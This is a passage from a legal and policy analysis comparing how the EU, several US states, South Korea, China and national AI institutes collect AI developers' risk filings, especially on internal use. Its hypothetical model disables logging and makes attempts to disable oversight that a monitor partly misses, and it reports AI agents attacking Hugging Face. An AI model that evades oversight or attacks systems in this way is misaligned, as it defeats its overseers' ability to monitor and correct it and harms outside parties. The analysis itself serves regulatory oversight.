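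Signatories submit documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, the Commission's secure submission platform, which also accepts notifications, incident reports and reports from non-signatories. The Code mentions a public link as another way to give access, so a signatory could publish the full report. The Commission provides a template for the public summary of a model's training content, but the only document it lists specifically for models with systemic risk is the chapter itself. Signatories therefore seem free to lay out a Model Report as they like.

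### The framework behind it

Signatories also send the AI Office their company-wide Safety and Security Framework. It sets out the company's risk tiers, what makes a risk acceptable, which safeguards each tier calls for, and when the company will run extra tests. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Californian frameworks serve a similar purpose, but SB 53 does not list such a forecast among their contents.

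The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days, and the same deadline applies to updates. Signatories have to publish the framework and the Model Report only in summarised form, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive details.

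The framework also lists who in the company is responsible for risk. Signatories define these responsibilities under Commitment 8. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of that commitment with a checklist for companies. It distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. A company can meet the Code's standard by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

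At least every 12 months after a model goes on sale, the company must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The duty to notify covers the framework and its updates but not this assessment. The record of lapses therefore stays inside the company unless the AI Office asks for it or an update includes the lapses.

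### Larkfield's release in Europe

Suppose Larkfield signed the chapter in August 2025. Its older model, L1, went on sale in the EU that spring, so Larkfield has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. L2 is its first model to need a Model Report. L2's internal approval, the logging failure and the release happen on the same dates as in the Californian example.

| Date | At Larkfield | What reaches the AI Office |
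|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Planners estimate that training L2 will take 4.1 × 10^26 operations | Nothing yet |
| 16 January | Larkfield notifies the Commission, three days before the deadline | The estimate and the method behind it |
| 13 February | The board confirms the framework, on the last permitted day | Nothing yet |
| 20 February | Fifth business day after confirmation | The unredacted framework |
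| 8 May | Managers approve L2 for use across the company | Nothing |
| 14 July | An L2 agent switches off logging for nine hours | Nothing, unless it counts as a serious incident |
| 1 September | L2 goes on sale in the EU | Interim report: reasons for proceeding, changes in the risk landscape |
| 22 September | 15th business day after release | Full Model Report |
| 13 November | Larkfield confirms an updated report, because L2 is about to gain control of users' browsers | Nothing yet |
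| 16 November | Browser control goes live | Nothing yet |
| 20 November | Fifth business day after confirmation | The updated report, with a list of changes |
| 20 May 2027 | Six months after the last update | Another update, unless an exception applies |

The AI Office learns of L2 228 days before its release, but at that point it knows only the model's approximate size. It receives the test results, samples and evaluators' reports three weeks after customers start using the model. Without the permitted delay, Larkfield would have had to submit them by the day of release. Signatories may start selling a model before officials have read its Model Report.

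The November update shows a similar but smaller gap. Larkfield finishes its assessment before giving L2 control of browsers, as the Code requires, but customers have the feature for four days before the AI Office receives the update.

The July logging failure should appear in the full report's section on loss of control, because signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks. The AI Office would then read about it on 22 September, eight days before Cal OES receives its quarterly summary. The office would also get details that Cal OES might not, since Larkfield can't describe its safeguards and their limitations in a single sentence. But the AI Office would learn of the failure only because Larkfield chose to sell L2.

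### A model that never goes on sale

If Larkfield had kept L2 for its own staff, it probably would not have had to file a Model Report. The duty applies when a company places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available there. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uses its own model does not supply it to anyone, in the ordinary sense of the word.

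The European Commission reads the phrase more broadly. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal work that outside customers' products or services depend on, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. This example is the converse of an exemption in recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, for a provider's own model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That could mean that the exemption never covers them, or only that they face extra duties once they are on the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

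Some cases are fairly easy under this test. If Larkfield used an unreleased L2 to screen job applicants in Dublin, that would affect their rights. If L2 ran the systems that deliver L1 to European customers, it would arguably be essential to a service.

The hardest case, and the one that worries researchers most, is L2 writing code and running experiments for its successor. The successor doesn't exist yet, and Larkfield could argue that its engineers could build it without L2, only more slowly. This argument weakens as models do more of the work.

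Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use and sets out arguments on each side. The argument for coverage is that the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, to organisations in the EU that deploy them, and to companies elsewhere when a system's output is used in the EU. The argument against it is that Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

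The research exemption applies only to models whose sole purpose is research. Pistillo notes that companies may also use internal models in their HR and legal departments, and a model that drafts contracts as well as doing research wouldn't qualify. The arguments for coverage are also weaker for the Model Report, because several of them concern AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the report concerns the underlying model. A company could be responsible for an internal system under the Act without owing the AI Office a report on the model inside it.

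Even when a company intends to sell a model, the report may not be due for a long time. Pistillo cites OpenAI's GPT-4, which was available inside the company for six months before its release in 2023. Under today's rules, the AI Office would have had a notification of the model's size during those months, and possibly the company's framework, but no Model Report.

Signatories still have duties during that time. They promise to proceed with developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. They also have to assess a model's risks throughout its life, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Larkfield would therefore have to judge whether L2 was safe enough for its own engineers to use in May, but it wouldn't have to send the AI Office that judgment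 until September.

Once a model is on sale, the Code can also cover versions the provider keeps in-house, because the Commission treats everything a provider later builds from the same pre-training run as the same model. If Larkfield trained L2 further without releasing the result, the stronger version would still be L2 on this reading. A large enough gain in ability could undermine the justification in the Model Report and oblige Larkfield to update it. A successor from a fresh pre-training run would count as a different model. The AI Office would learn of it through a notification, if Larkfield planned to sell it, and through the six-month outlook in L2's report.

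The AI Office can also learn of internal events through incident reports. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems, as serious incidents. A signatory must make its first report on such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

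## Filing duties elsewhere, and the withdrawn US federal rule

From 1 January 2027 Larkfield would have to send summaries of internal-use risk to California, New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois copied California's requirement almost word for word, together with its definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. They also copied most of its gaps. Neither legislature said what a summary must contain, and a developer that assesses nothing in a quarter still seems to have nothing to send. The laws differ in who controls the timetable, who can write further rules and, in Illinois, who checks the developer's compliance.

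South Korea and China wrote their own filing duties. The US federal government proposed one in 2024 that would have required more of developers than any of the three states now does, but withdrew it in 2025.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she did so on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

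The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the whole text. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the earlier version, which required large developers to keep a safety and security protocol and make unredacted copies available to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General. The final version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not include that requirement and instead gives officials a periodic summary of internal-use risk.

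A developer must send that summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it requests and the receiving office accepts. New York's office can refuse a proposed schedule, whereas Cal OES only receives notice of one. State guidance calls for each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

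The office can also write rules to implement the act, and may consider new reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to specify how long a summary should be, or to require test results and failed safeguards in it. Cal OES has no comparable power. It is unclear whether New York will use its power, but doing so could fix the problem of Larkfield's bare summary without a new statute.

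The recipient is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has long handled confidential company reports but has very little experience with AI evaluations. It may get some technical help from a new centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT on reviewing companies' safety frameworks. Those frameworks are public, however, and the private summaries will be harder to judge.

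New York also makes public which companies are subject to the law. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the developer's owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed one. The list will show how many companies should be sending summaries, a number that nobody outside Cal OES can work out for California, but it won't show whether a company has sent them.

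DIGIT can, after a hearing, fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file under the disclosure duty. The state has to go to court over a missing summary, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If L2 were trained in Texas and used only by Larkfield's engineers in California, Larkfield would not owe New York a summary about it. If a team in Manhattan started using L2, the model would arguably be operated partly in New York, and the duty would begin.

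The secrecy provision appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts from the state's public records law any report on internal-use risk filed under section 1421 of the act. But those reports are required by section 1422, and section 1421 covers public documents. A requester could argue that the exemption protects nothing. The argument would probably fail, because the act elsewhere requires DIGIT to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially" and the exemption itself plainly mentions internal use. The records law also has a general exception for trade secrets. Legislators could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

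New York's incident-reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that Hochul's government was also considering emergency shutdown mechanisms. As of 4 December 2026, the portal is open for registration, but the duties to publish and file have not begun.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

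Large frontier developers send their summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is much like Cal OES. The default schedule is again every three months, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs both the agency and the Attorney General in writing. Legislators added that the developer must send updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". New York's version clearly requires the office to agree to the schedule. In Illinois, the agency's agreement may apply only to the updates, so a developer that prefers to file once a year could fairly argue that it needs no permission.

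The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to send summaries has no later start date, so it apparently begins then. The duty to write and follow a safety framework, which has to cover internal use, begins a year later. For 2027, then, Illinois requires summaries of any assessments without itself requiring companies to carry them out. This will matter little in practice, since California has required the same companies to have frameworks since January 2026.

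The audits could be a stronger check on the summaries. Beginning in 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires companies to send the summaries and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must therefore check whether the company sent the summaries. The auditor may also see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and could compare a summary with the assessment behind it, though the act does not list that comparison among the auditor's tasks.

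In the report, the auditor must

- state whether the developer substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- set out the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Either may request access to the report, but again "with redactions", so the developer can withhold trade secrets and security-related details from the state as well as from the public. Yet the same act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that the state might obtain one. An investigation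 or a lawsuit seems the most likely way.

The audit itself has no deadline. A developer that hires its auditor in December 2028 would meet that year's duty to retain one, but the report might not reach the state until well into 2029.

The secrecy rules for the summaries are more carefully drafted than New York's. The public records exemption cites the right provision, and the agency and the Attorney General must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Penalties and the 72-hour incident deadline match New York's. Larger developers must also file an annual disclosure statement and pay a share of the agency's costs.

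One clause in the Illinois act could weaken its filing duty. The agency must designate federal laws or guidance that can stand in for the state's requirements, if they include equivalent incident reporting and audits. A developer that follows the designated federal rules counts as complying "with this Act" to that extent. The conditions for designation do not include summaries of internal-use risk. If Congress passed a law with audits and incident reports but no summaries, developers could argue that following it excused them from filing summaries in Illinois. New York has a similar clause, but it replaces only incident reporting.

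Larkfield's lawyers would probably meet all three duties by writing one summary that satisfies the most demanding recipient and sending it to Sacramento, New York and Springfield. If DIGIT insists on quarterly filing, a longer schedule in California saves the company almost no work. DIGIT may therefore set the standard for all three states, unless developers send each state only what its own law requires.

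### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by presidential decree. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results of these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT.

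The wording leaves open what "results" are. They could be findings, such as how often a model helped testers write working malware, or evidence that the company did what Article 32 asked, such as a description of its risk procedures. The act lets the ministry set the method of submission by notice, so officials can settle the question without new legislation.

The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the American states do, but added conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. When the act took effect, the ministry held that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all of them, which would mean the filing duty initially applied to no one. New York, with the same computing threshold, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register. Some of the difference may come from New York's definition, which also covers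 a developer that has only begun training a qualifying model. The rest presumably comes from Korea's additional conditions.

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent to submit the results for it if it exceeds certain revenue or user thresholds. Article 32 has no secrecy clause, so general law protects the results, chiefly through the trade secret exception in the statute on access to official information.

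The sanctions are light. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A large developer would worry more about a public dispute with the ministry than about the money.

The act defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so it probably does not cover a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research. The EU's Code probably does not cover such a company either.

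### China

China's filing duty is older and has far more filers. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. Providers submit their files to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which reviews them and passes them to the national office.

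Companies have to do this before launch, and officials can test the service and ask for changes, so the procedure resembles a licence even though it is officially a filing. The regulator had registered 346 generative services by the end of March 2025. It publishes their names but keeps the assessments private. Article 19 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential and providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms when an inspector asks.

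A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (known as TC260-003), shows what an assessment contains. It lists 31 risks under five headings:

| Heading | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of trade secrets | 5 |
| Infringement of other people's rights | 7 |
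| Inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services | 2 |

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for human checking, where 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also assembles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

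None of the 31 risks is about a model that helps build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The document's general provisions do instruct providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to the possible use of generative AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But the document attaches no test, pass mark or reporting item to that passage, so a provider could pass every numerical requirement without having measured any of these abilities.

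China's procedure gives officials much more detailed evidence than California's does, and they receive it before the public can use the service, but nearly all of it concerns the content the model generates. The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An unreleased model that writes code for its successor would therefore not come under Article 17.

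### The federal rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand information from companies, including for studies of the industrial base. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey shipyards and chip makers. Biden told the department to use it to collect information about training plans, the security of model weights and the results of red-team tests.

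The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and published a proposed rule on 11 September. The rule would have covered any US company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, and any that acquired a very large computing cluster. It had no revenue threshold and would have applied whether or not the company meant to sell the model.

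Filing would have worked in two steps. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of its current and planned activities. The bureau would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days for any follow-up. The questions were to cover

- the training of the model, and the physical and digital protection around it;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them;
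- red-team results, together with the steps the company had taken in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

Under the withdrawn US federal rule, a company that had once reported would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters if it had nothing new to report. Filing nothing would have been a violation, whereas in California it may be lawful.

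Larkfield estimated the size of L2's training run on 5 January 2026. Under the withdrawn rule, it would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, and the bureau could have had answers to its questions by late May, shortly after managers let the whole company use L2. The bureau's next round of questions would have followed in July, the month an agent switched off the logging. Cal OES would get its first summary on L2 only on 30 June, and the AI Office its first test results in September.

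The rule's confidentiality protection came from section 705(d) of the same statute. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish the information unless the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this prohibition risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A company that wilfully refuses to supply information faces the same maximum. The fine is trivial for an AI developer, but its executives would have reason to worry about prison.

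Republican critics in Congress objected that a statute about industrial production gave the president no authority to supervise private research. Defenders could reply that the rule required only information, and that industrial surveys are meant to cover matters such as the state of the country's AI industry. No court decided the matter. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and three days later he told agencies to review everything done under it and to suspend or rescind what conflicted with his policy. The Commerce Department never issued a final rule.

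Revoking the order left its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, in place. A later president could try the same approach without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which otherwise expires. Relying on an executive order also made the approach fragile, because a president could end it alone.

### Voluntary sharing in Washington and London

Since then, the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. In August 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to important new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and later renamed it CAISSI. Its staff test models themselves, and they can learn more this way than from a company's summary. But each company decides which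 models to offer, when, and for how long, and it can withdraw.

Two federal laws give some protection to companies that share information this way. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids government employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts such information from its disclosure requirements. Neither law specifies which parts of the government may see it. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they passed on test results this way, political staff would receive a technical body's findings without any rules written for the purpose. Some companies might then share less, although others might welcome the attention.

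On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord centred on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, so a signatory that kept every finding to itself would break no law.

The UK set up its own institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it too tests models by agreement, often before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No British statute requires developers to give the institute anything. It can publish findings, as it did for those two models, but normally with the company's agreement on what appears. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets the department withhold information it received in confidence.

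Voluntary testing can cover unreleased models more easily than the EU's Model Report can, because officials and companies only need to agree to it. But it requires the company's consent, and companies are least likely to offer the internal models they would rather not discuss.

### What companies have promised governments

Several developers have also promised in their own policies to tell governments about dangerous findings. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed protections stronger than its baseline standard. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 committed the company only to "aim to share information" with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. xAI wrote in its risk management framework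 that it would notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event.

These promises had different triggers. Anthropic's depended on what a model could do, so notice could come before release and before any harm. Google DeepMind's applied only if the company judged that safeguards had failed or fallen short. xAI's came closest to an incident report. None specified what a notice would contain.

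In May 2024, 16 companies made a broader promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish how they carried out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They said they would still share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". California's legislators later wrote the same arrangement into law, with subdivision (d) making the sharing mandatory. A company can rewrite its own promise at any time. In California, New York and Illinois, however, breaking a published framework violates the law, or will once the framework duty applies, so a promise to notify becomes enforceable if a developer includes it in its framework.

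### Whether federal law will displace the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq noted in its account of the RAISE Act. The order's targets include filing duties. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

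Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it. In 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hochul and Pritzker signed their final texts after the December order, and Skadden notes that Illinois did so despite strong opposition from the administration.

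Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2025 take very different approaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials on request, including code and model weights. Developers could not release a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would instead bar states for five years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the bill could suspend the three filing duties without replacing them. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New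 York and Illinois acts take effect.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who files | What | When | Recipient | Secrecy | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES | Exempt from public records law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
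| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories with a systemic-risk model; others report their own measures | Model Report | By market release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases; then updates | AI Office | EU secrecy rules | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT agrees to | DIGIT | Exempt from public records law, with a faulty cross-reference | In force from 1 January 2027 |
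| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California; also a redacted audit report | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; audits yearly from 2028 | State emergency agency; audits also to the Attorney General | Summaries exempt from public records law; redacted audits public | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Results of risk and incident measures | Left to ministry notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | General law on trade secrets | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period for fines |
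| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public services that can shape opinion | Security assessment, mostly of content | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Officials must protect trade secrets | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| US, proposed federal rule | Companies training models above 10^26 operations or acquiring very large clusters | Training plans, security, red-team results | Every quarter | Commerce Department | Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Abandoned in 2025 |
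| US, CAISSI agreements | Companies that agree | Access to models for testing | By agreement | CAISSI | Trade Secrets Act and records exemptions | Voluntary |
| UK, AI Security Institute | Companies that agree | Access to models for testing | By agreement, often before release | AI Security Institute | Agreement and records exemptions | Voluntary |

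## Who may read a filing or receive a copy

Larkfield's informative summary discloses that the company's monitor missed two of L2's eleven attempts to disable oversight, which an attacker would want to know. Once the summary reaches a government office, Larkfield no longer decides who reads it. California keeps it almost entirely from the public, but it is unclear which other officials may see it. In the EU, more people may read a filing, under clearer rules, and a member of the public has a small chance of obtaining part of a Model Report.

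### Inside Cal OES

Section 22757.13(b)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code requires Cal OES to restrict reports related to internal use to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information" and to protect them from unauthorised access. The California Legislature did not define a need to know. The word "specific" presumably excludes an official who merely works on AI in general. It is less clear who qualifies, because a need to know normally comes from a task, and the act assigns Cal OES staff no task involving the summaries, although they must review the incident reports that developers send. An official who wants to read a summary has to rely on the agency's general job of preparing for emergencies.

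"Personnel" is also vague, since the clause does not limit it to Cal OES's own employees. An agency with few AI specialists might want an outside evaluator to explain a summary, and it is unclear whether such a contractor would count as personnel.

This matters because Cal OES runs the portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which by statute includes representatives of many bodies, among them the Attorney General's office, the Highway Patrol, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security. Cal OES does not explain on its filing page who reads the filings. An FBI agent posted to the centre could be "personnel" in the ordinary sense, and could well need to know about a model that attacks other companies' servers. A summary might therefore reach a federal official without Cal OES sending it anywhere.

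SB 53 contains no penalty for an official who leaks a summary, as its fines apply only to large frontier developers. General law on trade secrets and state employment would have to cover a leak. SB 53 also sets no waiting period before someone who has read one developer's summaries can go to work for another, and people in this field change jobs often. Of Ziosi's collaborators on the Carnegie Endowment's report about SB 53, one writer has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser is now at OpenAI.

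### The public records exemption

According to a City of Seal Beach handbook, California agencies must disclose virtually any public document unless a statute exempts it or the need for confidentiality clearly outweighs the public's right to see it. The state constitution requires courts to interpret limits on access narrowly, and requires legislators who create a new limit to identify the interest it protects and why that interest needs protecting.

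In Section 6 of SB 53, legislators give safety as their only reason for limiting public access to incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from employees. They do not mention trade secrets there, although elsewhere in the act trade secrets are grounds for redacting a published document.

The exemption in section 22757.13(f) is broader than this reason justifies. It covers every report of an internal-use assessment, whether or not the contents are dangerous. Larkfield's bare summary would not help an attacker, but it is exempt just like the informative one, and no official has to weigh the public interest in releasing it.

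The exemption does not mention the letter in which a developer tells Cal OES its schedule, or a log of the dates on which summaries arrived, and anyone could request these. Cal OES might invoke the general balancing test, but it would struggle to explain how releasing a date threatens public safety. The act's instruction to construe it liberally helps the agency a little, though the constitutional rule on access probably matters more. If so, a member of the public could find out by written request which developers file and whether any are late.

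California agencies may generally release exempt records if they choose, but the need-to-know clause stops Cal OES from doing so here. A developer that learned of a planned release could sue to prevent it, because a state appeal court allowed this kind of lawsuit in a 2012 case about a school district's records.

### Passing a summary to other officials

Subdivision (e) allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send incident reports and reports from covered employees (staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents) to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The subdivision does not mention the internal-use summaries.

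A search found no legal commentary on the omission, so this analysis is an interpretation of the text. The omission could mean that Cal OES must keep the summaries to itself, or that legislators left its ordinary powers to share information unchanged.

The case for a ban starts with the next subdivision, which exempts incident reports, reports of internal-use assessments and employee reports from the records law. The legislature's findings list the same three. Subdivision (e) names only two of them, so a court could easily conclude that legislators left out the assessment summaries on purpose. Legislators also left the summaries out of the annual report on incidents. The bill's history fits this reading too. Legislators had just made the assessments confidential to meet opponents' objections, and limiting who could read them could have been part of the compromise.

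The argument against reading subdivision (e) as a ban is that it grants one permission, and an agency can have others. The law that created the cybersecurity centre requires it to coordinate information sharing with local, state and federal agencies, while preserving business confidentiality. The Public Records Act also accounts for this kind of exchange. An agency normally loses the right to withhold a document once it shows the document to an outsider, but it keeps that right if the outsider is another public agency that agrees to keep the document confidential.

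SB 53's wording offers some support for reading the need-to-know rule as allowing access outside Cal OES. The rule covers "any reports related to internal use", which could include an incident report about a model used in-house. Subdivision (e) allows officials to send that incident report to the federal government. If both provisions apply to the same report, the need-to-know rule can't exclude everyone outside Cal OES. But the rule directly follows the sentence that sets up the portal for summaries, so "reports" may mean only those summaries.

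Enforcement is a stronger argument. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to send a compliant summary or makes a misleading statement in one. If Cal OES could not show the Attorney General what it had received, enforcement would depend on the developer volunteering the evidence, or on a subpoena issued without knowing whether anything was wrong. A ban on sharing filings with the Governor would also be odd, because Cal OES is legally part of the Governor's office.

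A September 2025 analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection leaves unclear whether Cal OES may share reports on internal use with other officials. The staff wrote that the amendments gave Cal OES discretion to "share reports" with the Governor, state departments or the Legislature, without specifying which reports. They added that reports on internal use remained "shielded from public disclosure", which suggests that they were concerned about disclosure to the public, not to other officials. But in their point-by-point summary of the bill, they listed only incident and employee reports as documents that officials could pass on.

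On balance, the better reading is that Cal OES may show a summary to officials elsewhere who need it for a particular job, such as enforcing the act or protecting a dam from an attack. The argument for sharing is weakest for the Legislature, whose members would mostly want the summaries for general oversight. In practice, the ban may still lead a cautious Cal OES to withhold summaries, because the developer could sue if the agency shared one, while nobody could easily sue it for refusing.

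After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, California took the view that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Without an incident report, officials had nothing to pass on under subdivision (e). Attorney General Rob Bonta instead demanded information from OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company on 16 November 2026. His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI has replied that it engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations.

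If OpenAI filed any summaries of internal-use risk, they would have been obvious evidence in California's lawsuit, but press accounts of the suit do not mention them. The claims are public nuisance and unfair business practices, not a breach of SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta calls the true extent of the company's violations "unknown" because of its lack of transparency. He might never have seen a summary, or he might have seen one as thin as Larkfield's bare version.

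The recommendations Newsom released that week would extend incident reporting to government agencies. CalMatters lists no change to the rules on who may read the summaries.

### Readers of a Model Report

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, along with public and national security. They may ask only for strictly necessary data, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article covers any information officials obtain in carrying out their tasks, so it protects a Model Report even though signing the Code of Practice is voluntary.

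The EU's founding treaties add a duty of professional secrecy, which continues after an official leaves the job. An AI Office employee who joins a developer must therefore still keep its rivals' secrets. California's legislators left this point to general law.

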